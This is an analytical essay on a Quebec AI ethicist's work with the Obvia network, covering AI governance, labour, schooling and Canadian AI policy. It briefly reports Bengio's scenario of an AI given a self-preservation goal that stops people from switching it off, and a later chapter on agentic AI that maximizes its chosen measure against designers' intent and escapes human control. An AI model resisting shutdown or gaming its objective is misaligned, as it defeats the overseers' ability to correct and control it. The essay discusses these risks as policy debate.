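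Langlois also sits on the advisory board of Z-Inspection, a process for assessing how trustworthy an AI system is. According to Obvia's *New Partnership with Z-Inspection®*, assessors develop scenarios of a system in its social setting and look for ethical concerns and tensions between them. They can do this at different stages of the system's life. In the hypothetical ministry, they might follow one wrongly flagged claim from the algorithm's score to the suspended payment and the appeal. This is closer than a general questionnaire to the case-by-case deliberation that Langlois favours, but it takes expert time for each system.

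### Generative AI and the question of loss of control

ChatGPT, released in late 2022, gave millions of people direct use of a system that generates text. Obvia again responded collectively a year later, with *Un an après l'arrivée de ChatGPT* (Marchildon, Boine et al., 2024), a set of reflections by eleven authors, including Langlois. It recommended treating ethics initiatives as a process instead of a list of principles, which extended Langlois's position on charters to generative AI.

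Yoshua Bengio was more alarmed. He prompted a panel discussion in Montréal on 14 August 2023. Obvia, Mila and the research consortium IVADO turned it into the first issue of a series on AI's effects on society, which IVADO (2024) announced on 2 April. Langlois and two people from IVADO were the scientific directors, and she wrote the introduction. She recalled in a note that Bengio, as a co-investigator, had supported Obvia's creation, so the COVI dispute had been between associates.

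Bengio, Lequesne and colleagues (2024) answer seven questions in writing in the published dialogue *The Major Risks of Generative AI*. Bengio expected human-level AI within two decades and possibly within a few years. He grouped the dangers into deliberate misuse, excessive concentration of power, and loss of control. He wrote that people could lose control most simply by giving a powerful AI the central goal of preserving itself. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, and if it were more competent than humans in enough areas, nobody could be sure who would win. He wanted faster regulation, far more safety research, secure laboratories to develop defences, and a government ban on powerful systems that nobody could convincingly show to be safe.

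Jocelyn Maclure, by then a philosophy professor at McGill University, disagreed about the last danger. He saw nothing in recent progress to suggest that an uncontrollable superintelligence was imminent or even likely, and he doubted that entities with no will of their own would seek to dominate people. He also thought it plausible that some properties of intelligence depend on living cells and a body.

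These arguments only partly answer Bengio's. In Bengio's scenario humans supply the goal, so the machine needs no will of its own in Maclure's sense. It also does not have to think like a person, and Bengio expected that future AI might interpret the world very differently from us. Maclure's point about living bodies would count against the scenario only if lacking such a body also limited what machines can do, and Maclure granted that all such theories were still speculative.

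Caroline Lequesne, a legal scholar at Université Côte d'Azur, accepted that the darkest scenarios were possible, even probable, but feared "the sacrifice of the present in the name of a hypothetical future" while pornographic deepfakes and political manipulation were already doing harm. Sonja Solomun, a communication researcher at McGill, was most concerned that a handful of companies were making decisions for billions of people. The political scientist Hugo Loiseau recommended the nuclear non-proliferation regime as a model, though he reported that non-proliferation was hardly working for cyberweapons.

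On ethical competence, the entrepreneur Juliette Powell proposed that computer engineers train and regularly recertify in responsible AI, as members of other engineering professions do, and be liable for the harm their systems cause. This would give compulsory courses an enforcement mechanism that Langlois's version lacks. Liability would give engineers a reason to use what they had learned, whereas a certificate would only prove that they had passed.

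Langlois's own words appear only in the one-page introduction. She attributes the forecast of human-level AI to Bengio without endorsing or disputing it. She is more definite about democracy, writing that fake news and deepfakes undermine public confidence and that social networks speed up their spread. She accepts that machines already exceed people in memory and in analysing large amounts of data, but says they still fall short in sensitivity, free will, empathy and imagination. She also asks what anyone hopes to achieve by surpassing human abilities, and whether the aim is to reduce people's autonomy.

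Her text uses the word "extinction" for the possible disappearance of human characteristics. In the English version, she seems to call a series of questions speculative, including whether technology will replace humans within twenty years, and adds that no one can answer them. But the French version, in *Les risques majeurs de l'IA générative* (Bengio, Lequesne and colleagues, 2024), applies "relativement spéculative" only to the question about human characteristics. Quoting her as dismissing the risk of human extinction would therefore be a mistake.

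She does not take up Bengio's self-preservation scenario or his proposed ban, or call for a pause in development. The host of a debate has good reason to stay neutral, so these omissions are weak evidence of her private views. Her one general claim, that society can still decide what place to give technology, is in tension with her description of technological advances as inevitable. In 2020 she and her colleagues wanted the public to judge whether COVI was worth building at all, and that judgement means little if the advance will come anyway.

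The dialogue ends with an unsigned conclusion that attributes the disagreement over loss of control partly to different ideas of human intelligence. The contributors were much closer on policy. Maclure, the most sceptical about superintelligence, called for strong state intervention, with new AI laws and taxes on large web companies.

### Prêt pour l'IA

Quebec was considering its own law during the same months. In April 2023 the government asked the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, the province's innovation council, to lead a non-partisan public reflection on how to regulate AI. Under Luc Sirois, Quebec's chief innovator, the council consulted nearly 250 experts on six broad themes. It completed its report, *Prêt pour l'IA* (2024), in January and presented it to the government in February.

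Langlois co-led the working group on democracy, the environment, and arts and culture. The group started from a survey of the field by the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec. *État de situation* (October 2023) found that Quebec had begun to study AI's effects and develop tools for responsible use but still had much to do. In January 2024 Langlois, Maclure and Fallaha published the thematic report on these topics. Langlois thus spent part of the winter working with the panel's main sceptic about superintelligence while preparing a publication built around Bengio's warnings.

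Above all, the council recommended that Quebec adopt a framework law on AI, which would set general principles and duties and leave the details to later regulations. Langlois was one of many contributors, but the recommendation fits the position she had taken with Régis three years earlier. It also fits their worry about timing, since a government can amend regulations faster than a statute as the technology changes. However, a framework law may do very little until the government adopts the regulations.

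Other governments had already taken steps to govern AI. In a March 2024 summary of the report, Obvia (2024) listed it alongside a British white paper from March 2023, an American executive order from October 2023 and the European Union's AI Act, which all 27 member states had approved in February. The European act imposes obligations according to risk, and in the dialogue Lequesne and Solomun had both treated it as a promising starting point.

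Obvia continued to call for regulation after *Prêt pour l'IA*. Its *Status Report on the Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology* (2025) describes organizations adopting AI in conditions "too often marked by a lack of regulation", and in announcing it Obvia (2025) called for progress on governance and regulation. Both statements come from the network as a whole and concern AI in society generally, so neither is a verdict on the Quebec government's response to *Prêt pour l'IA*.

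## Work, public trust and national AI policy (late 2024 to 2026)

After the reports of early 2024, Langlois returned to her department's subject, work. In *AI's two paths*, a December 2025 interview in The Korea Times, she said that the idea of a widespread replacement of humans does not match research findings.

Langlois was speaking in Seoul, where Korea University's School of Cybersecurity and Privacy had invited her for a year, according to Obvia. The school had signed a memorandum of understanding with Obvia in spring 2024. She arrived in September 2025 and, Obvia reports, represented the observatory at the International AI Standards Summit on 2 and 3 December. Tania Saba, a professor of industrial relations at Université de Montréal, became interim executive director and still held that post in June 2026. IID's profile of Langlois lists her as director general but is undated, so it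 does not show whether she has returned.

### Jobs and human abilities

In the interview, Langlois predicted that AI will mostly automate specific tasks, often repetitive ones, so that roles are redistributed and AI supports workers instead of replacing them. She attributed the point about tasks to Obvia's research. She also said that education, healthcare, social work and justice depend on listening, contextual judgement and emotional understanding, which she called "dimensions AI cannot reproduce". One sentence earlier, she had made the much weaker claim that such abilities are "difficult to replicate".

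The two need separate evidence, because either could be true without the other. A hospital might keep its nurses even if a machine listened just as well, and a company might save money by dismissing people whose judgement no machine can match. Langlois gave the example of newsrooms, where AI could write up sports scores, weather reports and financial summaries while journalists use the time saved for investigation and fact-checking. A publisher could instead employ fewer journalists. She seemed to accept this when she said that the future of work depends largely on the political, economic and social decisions people make now.

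The Quebec figures partly support the forecast. Obvia's *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), a collective report whose chapter on work Langlois did not write, cites figures from the province's statistics institute showing that nearly 60% of jobs in Quebec have a high potential exposure to AI, yet the employment rate rose in 2025. Employment did fall between 2024 and 2025 in some sectors, by more than 5% in information and cultural industries and by almost 2% in manufacturing. The chapter does not attribute these losses to AI without finer analysis. It says that job losses in American computing have made the old question about replacement relevant again, but that it is too early to know whether they are a warning.

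An overall employment rate can hide trouble for people at the start of their careers. The chapter raises the possibility that if AI takes over the simple tasks juniors used to learn on, a firm could keep all its experienced staff but have no entry-level jobs. IVADO's *IA au travail* (2026) describes a study of 26 people with up to ten years' experience who kept a diary of their AI use for one working week that summer. They mostly saw AI as assistance and not as an immediate threat to their jobs, but some found that new tasks filled the time they saved. Their accounts also suggest that people who routinely delegate their thinking get fewer chances to develop judgement. All 26 were already using AI at work, so the study could not include anyone who had failed to find a first job because of AI.

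The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of whether AI is limited to tasks. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025, shortly before Langlois's interview. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These projects are complete pieces of work that a client would pay for, so AI is no longer limited to "repetitive or low value-added" tasks. The model still fell short on more than half of the projects, and most jobs also involve colleagues, clients and responsibility for mistakes, although completing such projects is a freelancer's job.

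The index does not measure listening or care. The health chapter of Obvia's 2026 report cites more relevant evidence, a study by Heinz and colleagues of a therapeutic chatbot. Users' symptoms of depression and anxiety fell significantly, and they rated their bond with the chatbot as comparable to one with a human therapist. This result counts against Langlois's claim, at least for some patients, if "reproduce" means having the same effect on the person. The study is not evidence either way if the word means that a machine truly understands anyone's feelings, but the claim then offers workers little protection, because an employer can be satisfied with the effect.

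Langlois made a better argument about journalism when she said, "Humans must remain responsible for what is published." Quebec's professional order of psychoeducators took the same position in a June 2025 guide, which makes professionals fully responsible for every act, whatever AI system they use. The need for human responsibility is a reason to keep people in these jobs even if AI becomes very good.

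### The school dropout project

A year before the interview, Langlois had examined how an AI system can change a profession without eliminating any posts. Her example came from schools, where she had done most of her early research. She presented it in a lecture, *IA générative dans l'éducation* (Langlois, 2024), on 3 December 2024 at a conference on AI and work organized by the French working-conditions agency Anact and the International Labour Organization. Despite the lecture's title, the system was predictive rather than generative. It was meant to identify pupils likely to drop out of Quebec's primary and secondary schools.

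Quebec's education ministry and the bodies that run its public schools were working through a centre of expertise in AI whose partners included Obvia, Mila and IVADO. In June 2022 they planned to build six AI systems and run a pilot, and parental consent and privacy were already issues. That summer researchers reviewed the known causes of dropping out and the ethics of AI in education. In 2023 the project narrowed to two systems, and school staff and managers received training. By the end of 2024 the project had a guidance document, a diagnostic sheet and a library of code that followed good ethical practice, and a survey had just begun on whether parents found the idea acceptable.

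The choice of data affects how much weight a teacher's judgement carries. Schools mainly used marks to identify pupils at risk, because marks are easy to obtain. Quebec schools also have a mission to socialize pupils and qualify them for later life, and marks are a poor measure of either. Suppose a model flags a fifteen-year-old girl with poor results. Her teacher knows that she has started coming to class regularly and has made friends there, but nobody has recorded this. If the school treats the score as the starting point, the teacher has to dispute it with knowledge that looks anecdotal.

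Drawing on a 2023 Obvia study by Vallerand, Langlois reported that teachers also worried about being monitored. Managers could sort a list of at-risk pupils by class and use it to monitor their teachers, especially if the model also included data such as whether a teacher was fully qualified. Teachers also feared that the system would impose standard methods on them. Langlois wanted them to be able to act on the system's information without being subject to it, and she asked whether any of this would really improve pupils' lives.

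These were fears about a planned system, and her slides include no results for pupils or teachers. The timetable also falls short of the ethics by design that Langlois and her colleagues had asked of COVI, because the survey of parents came more than two years after the decision to build the system. Obvia was a partner in the project, so the criticism applies to Langlois's own network too.

### The submission to Ottawa

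In October 2025 the federal government was consulting on a new national AI strategy. Saba and Langlois (2025) responded on Obvia's behalf in *Government Consultation on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*. They began by contrasting Canada's strength in AI research with its slow use of the results. Only 12.2% of businesses reported using AI in the second quarter of 2025. They blamed high costs, outdated computer systems, legal uncertainty and a lack of awareness of what the tools can do, among other obstacles. They also noted that only 40% of Canadians thought AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 83% of people in China.

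Their central claim is that trust "should not be viewed as a communication strategy". A publicity campaign can't change how a system handles personal data or whether anyone answers for its errors. They argue that a government earns trust by making models transparent, involving the people concerned and holding public and private actors to account, and that adoption then follows.

The figures they cite do not establish this sequence. Saba and Langlois do not argue that China governs AI better than Canada, so the gap in optimism must have other causes as well. Their list of what builds trust includes familiarity, which people gain by using AI, so adoption may build trust as well as result from it. Distrust may not be the main obstacle to adoption for businesses. The Government of Canada's *Stratégie nationale d'intelligence artificielle du Canada* (2026), which resulted from the consultation,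 cites a Statistics Canada finding that 78% of firms without AI did not see how it would improve their goods or services. Still, Saba and Langlois are right that trust without safeguards would be misplaced, which is a good reason for safeguards even if adoption stays at 12%.

The submission sets out seven priorities:

1. Make the social sciences central to the design and regulation of technology.
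2. Invest in people's skills.
3. Govern AI with its environmental costs in view.
4. Base ethical governance on citizen participation.
5. Protect Canadian culture and media and make them easier to find online.
6. Protect data and make public digital projects transparent.
7. Lead the world in disclosure standards for trustworthy AI.

Under the second priority, Saba and Langlois ask the government to promote negotiation and social dialogue about AI at work and to support unions as they adapt. They ask it to "encourage" these measures but don't propose a legal duty to negotiate. This looks weak given Obvia's 2026 report, which found that it is hard to limit the harm from algorithmic management (the use of algorithms to do a manager's work) through negotiation, even where unions and institutions have resources. Workers on delivery platforms have very little bargaining power.

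The environmental proposals are more concrete. Saba and Langlois recommend a national strategy of "digital sobriety", using digital technology sparingly to reduce its environmental impact. The government would measure and publish the footprint of AI systems and add environmental criteria to its funding programmes, purchasing rules and technical standards. A supplier bidding for a public contract could lose points if its system uses a lot of energy.

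On ethics, the submission recommends that Ottawa align itself with UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, which governments use to evaluate how prepared they are to apply UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Obvia leads the research committee applying the methodology in Quebec, so it has relevant experience but also an interest in the tool's wider use. It also has an interest in the submission's final request, that Ottawa strengthen research bodies "such as Obvia".

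The seventh priority continues Langlois's earlier thinking about ethics charters and law. She, Saba and Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin are studying how voluntary standards on the treatment of workers and on sustainability can develop into regulation. For example, a company might start by voluntarily publishing how many employees it has retrained after introducing AI. Once enough companies report in the same way, a regulator could require all of them to do so. The submission calls for a mix of legislation and voluntary measures, depending on how automated a system is and how widespread its effects are. It does not specify what would trigger the change from voluntary to compulsory. Langlois and Régis acknowledged in 2021 that companies can use a voluntary period to delay regulation, and the proposal includes nothing to prevent this.

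### Adoption, safeguards and advanced AI

The submission's two overall aims are to speed up the safe adoption of AI and to build public trust while strengthening skills and security. Saba and Langlois treat these aims as complementary, and they often are, since legal uncertainty can slow adoption. But real consultation takes time, as the school project showed, and digital sobriety means some uses of AI should not go ahead. Saba and Langlois don't say which aim should take priority when the two conflict.

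The submission also barely addresses the safety of the most advanced models. It covers deepfakes, disinformation, discrimination, cybersecurity and personal data, but not loss of control, the testing of powerful models before release or their use by people planning serious harm. Langlois knew these arguments well, having introduced the published debate with Yoshua Bengio the year before. The consultation was about national priorities in general, and Obvia may have left the subject to specialists in AI safety. Even so, the submission does not mention that some of Canada's best-known AI researchers consider it urgent.

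Obvia gave the subject much more space a few months later, in the ethics chapter of its 2026 report. Aliya Affdal, Hazar Haidar and Emmanuelle Marceau wrote the chapter, which deals with agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. They describe how such a system can maximize the measure its designers chose without doing what the designers intended. They discuss loss of human control and Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting on it. They also ask, without answering, whether governments should consider moratoria, or capability thresholds beyond which nobody should develop certain agents. Langlois did not co-write the chapter, so it is evidence of a change in Obvia's agenda but not in her views.

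### Quebec's digital identity law

Saba and Langlois used a Quebec law, Bill 82, to support their argument about trust. The law, adopted on 23 October 2025, concerns a national digital identity, which residents use to prove who they are to online public services. Four Obvia researchers, led by Hugo Loiseau, had submitted a brief on the bill to a National Assembly committee. Langlois did not sign the brief, but she had co-written a 2024 Obvia guide on digital identity and sat on the committee advising the ministry of cybersecurity and digital technology.

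According to the submission, her participation and the researchers' expertise "contributed to the shaping of the bill". This is Obvia's own account of its influence, and it doesn't name a clause that changed as a result. Obvia also presents the Quebec experience as showing that public digital projects succeed only with public trust. That may well be true, but the law was at most days old when the submission appeared, and evidence would have to come from how many people use the service and whether it keeps their data safe.

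### Canada's 2026 strategy

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the federal strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. Its main targets are to raise AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034 and to create 250,000 AI-related jobs within five years (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, 2026). Like the submission, the strategy treats trust as the condition for adoption. The table sets Obvia's priorities beside the measures closest to them.

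| Saba and Langlois, October 2025 | Government of Canada, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Social sciences in design and regulation | Statistics Canada to track AI's effects on society and jobs |
| Skills and dialogue at work | Free AI training; up to 90,000 jobs and placements for young people; unions in sectoral workforce alliances |
| Environmental criteria and digital sobriety | Clean electricity and environmental standards for new data centres |
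| Ethical governance with citizen participation | New online safety laws; $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| Culture and media | $50 million to help creators use AI; tools to protect and promote French |
| Data protection and transparency | A stronger consumer privacy law; work on marking AI-generated content |
| Disclosure standards | Certification of trustworthy AI products; renewed funding for standards |

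The two documents are closest on skills and privacy. The strategy promises that employees will help guide adoption, but it gives unions a defined role mainly in identifying skills gaps and planning training. A union could help retrain call-centre staff without having any say in whether the employer automates the call centre. Certification shows buyers that a product is reliable, whereas the disclosure standards Saba and Langlois wanted would make companies report their effects on their workers and the environment.

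Obvia and the Canadian government disagree most about the environment. Obvia wanted Canada to use less digital technology where it could. The government plans large data centres with 850 megawatts of computing capacity by 2030, and possibly 2,300 megawatts later, and argues that Canada's electricity is clean enough to make this sustainable. Clean electricity lowers the emissions from each calculation but doesn't limit the number of calculations.

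On advanced AI, by contrast, the government went further than Obvia had asked. Besides funding the AI Safety Institute, which will evaluate models, it promises to work with leading AI companies to counter national security threats. It also backs research on models with safety built in and singles out LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025.

The government promises a "safety-first approach grounded in law", as quoted in Law360 Canada's *Legislative, regulatory changes are coming*. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault, in *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), expects targeted rules for particular risks rather than an overarching AI law. This is compatible with the submission, which did not ask for an overarching law, but differs from the framework law that *Prêt pour l'IA* had recommended for Quebec. CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026) described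 the strategy as light on timelines and details.

Obvia (2026) responded enthusiastically to the strategy in its statement of 5 June, calling it balanced and coherent and saying that it reflected several of the priorities in the submission. The quotations in the statement are from Saba, and nothing in it can be attributed to Langlois personally. Obvia did not criticize the strategy directly, but it listed work it meant to continue, including bringing the social sciences into AI governance, supporting citizen participation and taking better account of the environment. These are among the priorities that the strategy met least well. Participation had already been contentious. Obvia had reported on its website that a coalition of civil society groups had organized its own public consultation after concerns about the federal process.

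Saba said the most urgent task was to measure the strategy's effects, because the government would need to experiment and correct its course. The strategy has numerical targets for adoption, jobs and economic growth but not for trust, although it cites a survey that ranked Canada 42nd out of 47 countries for trust in AI systems.
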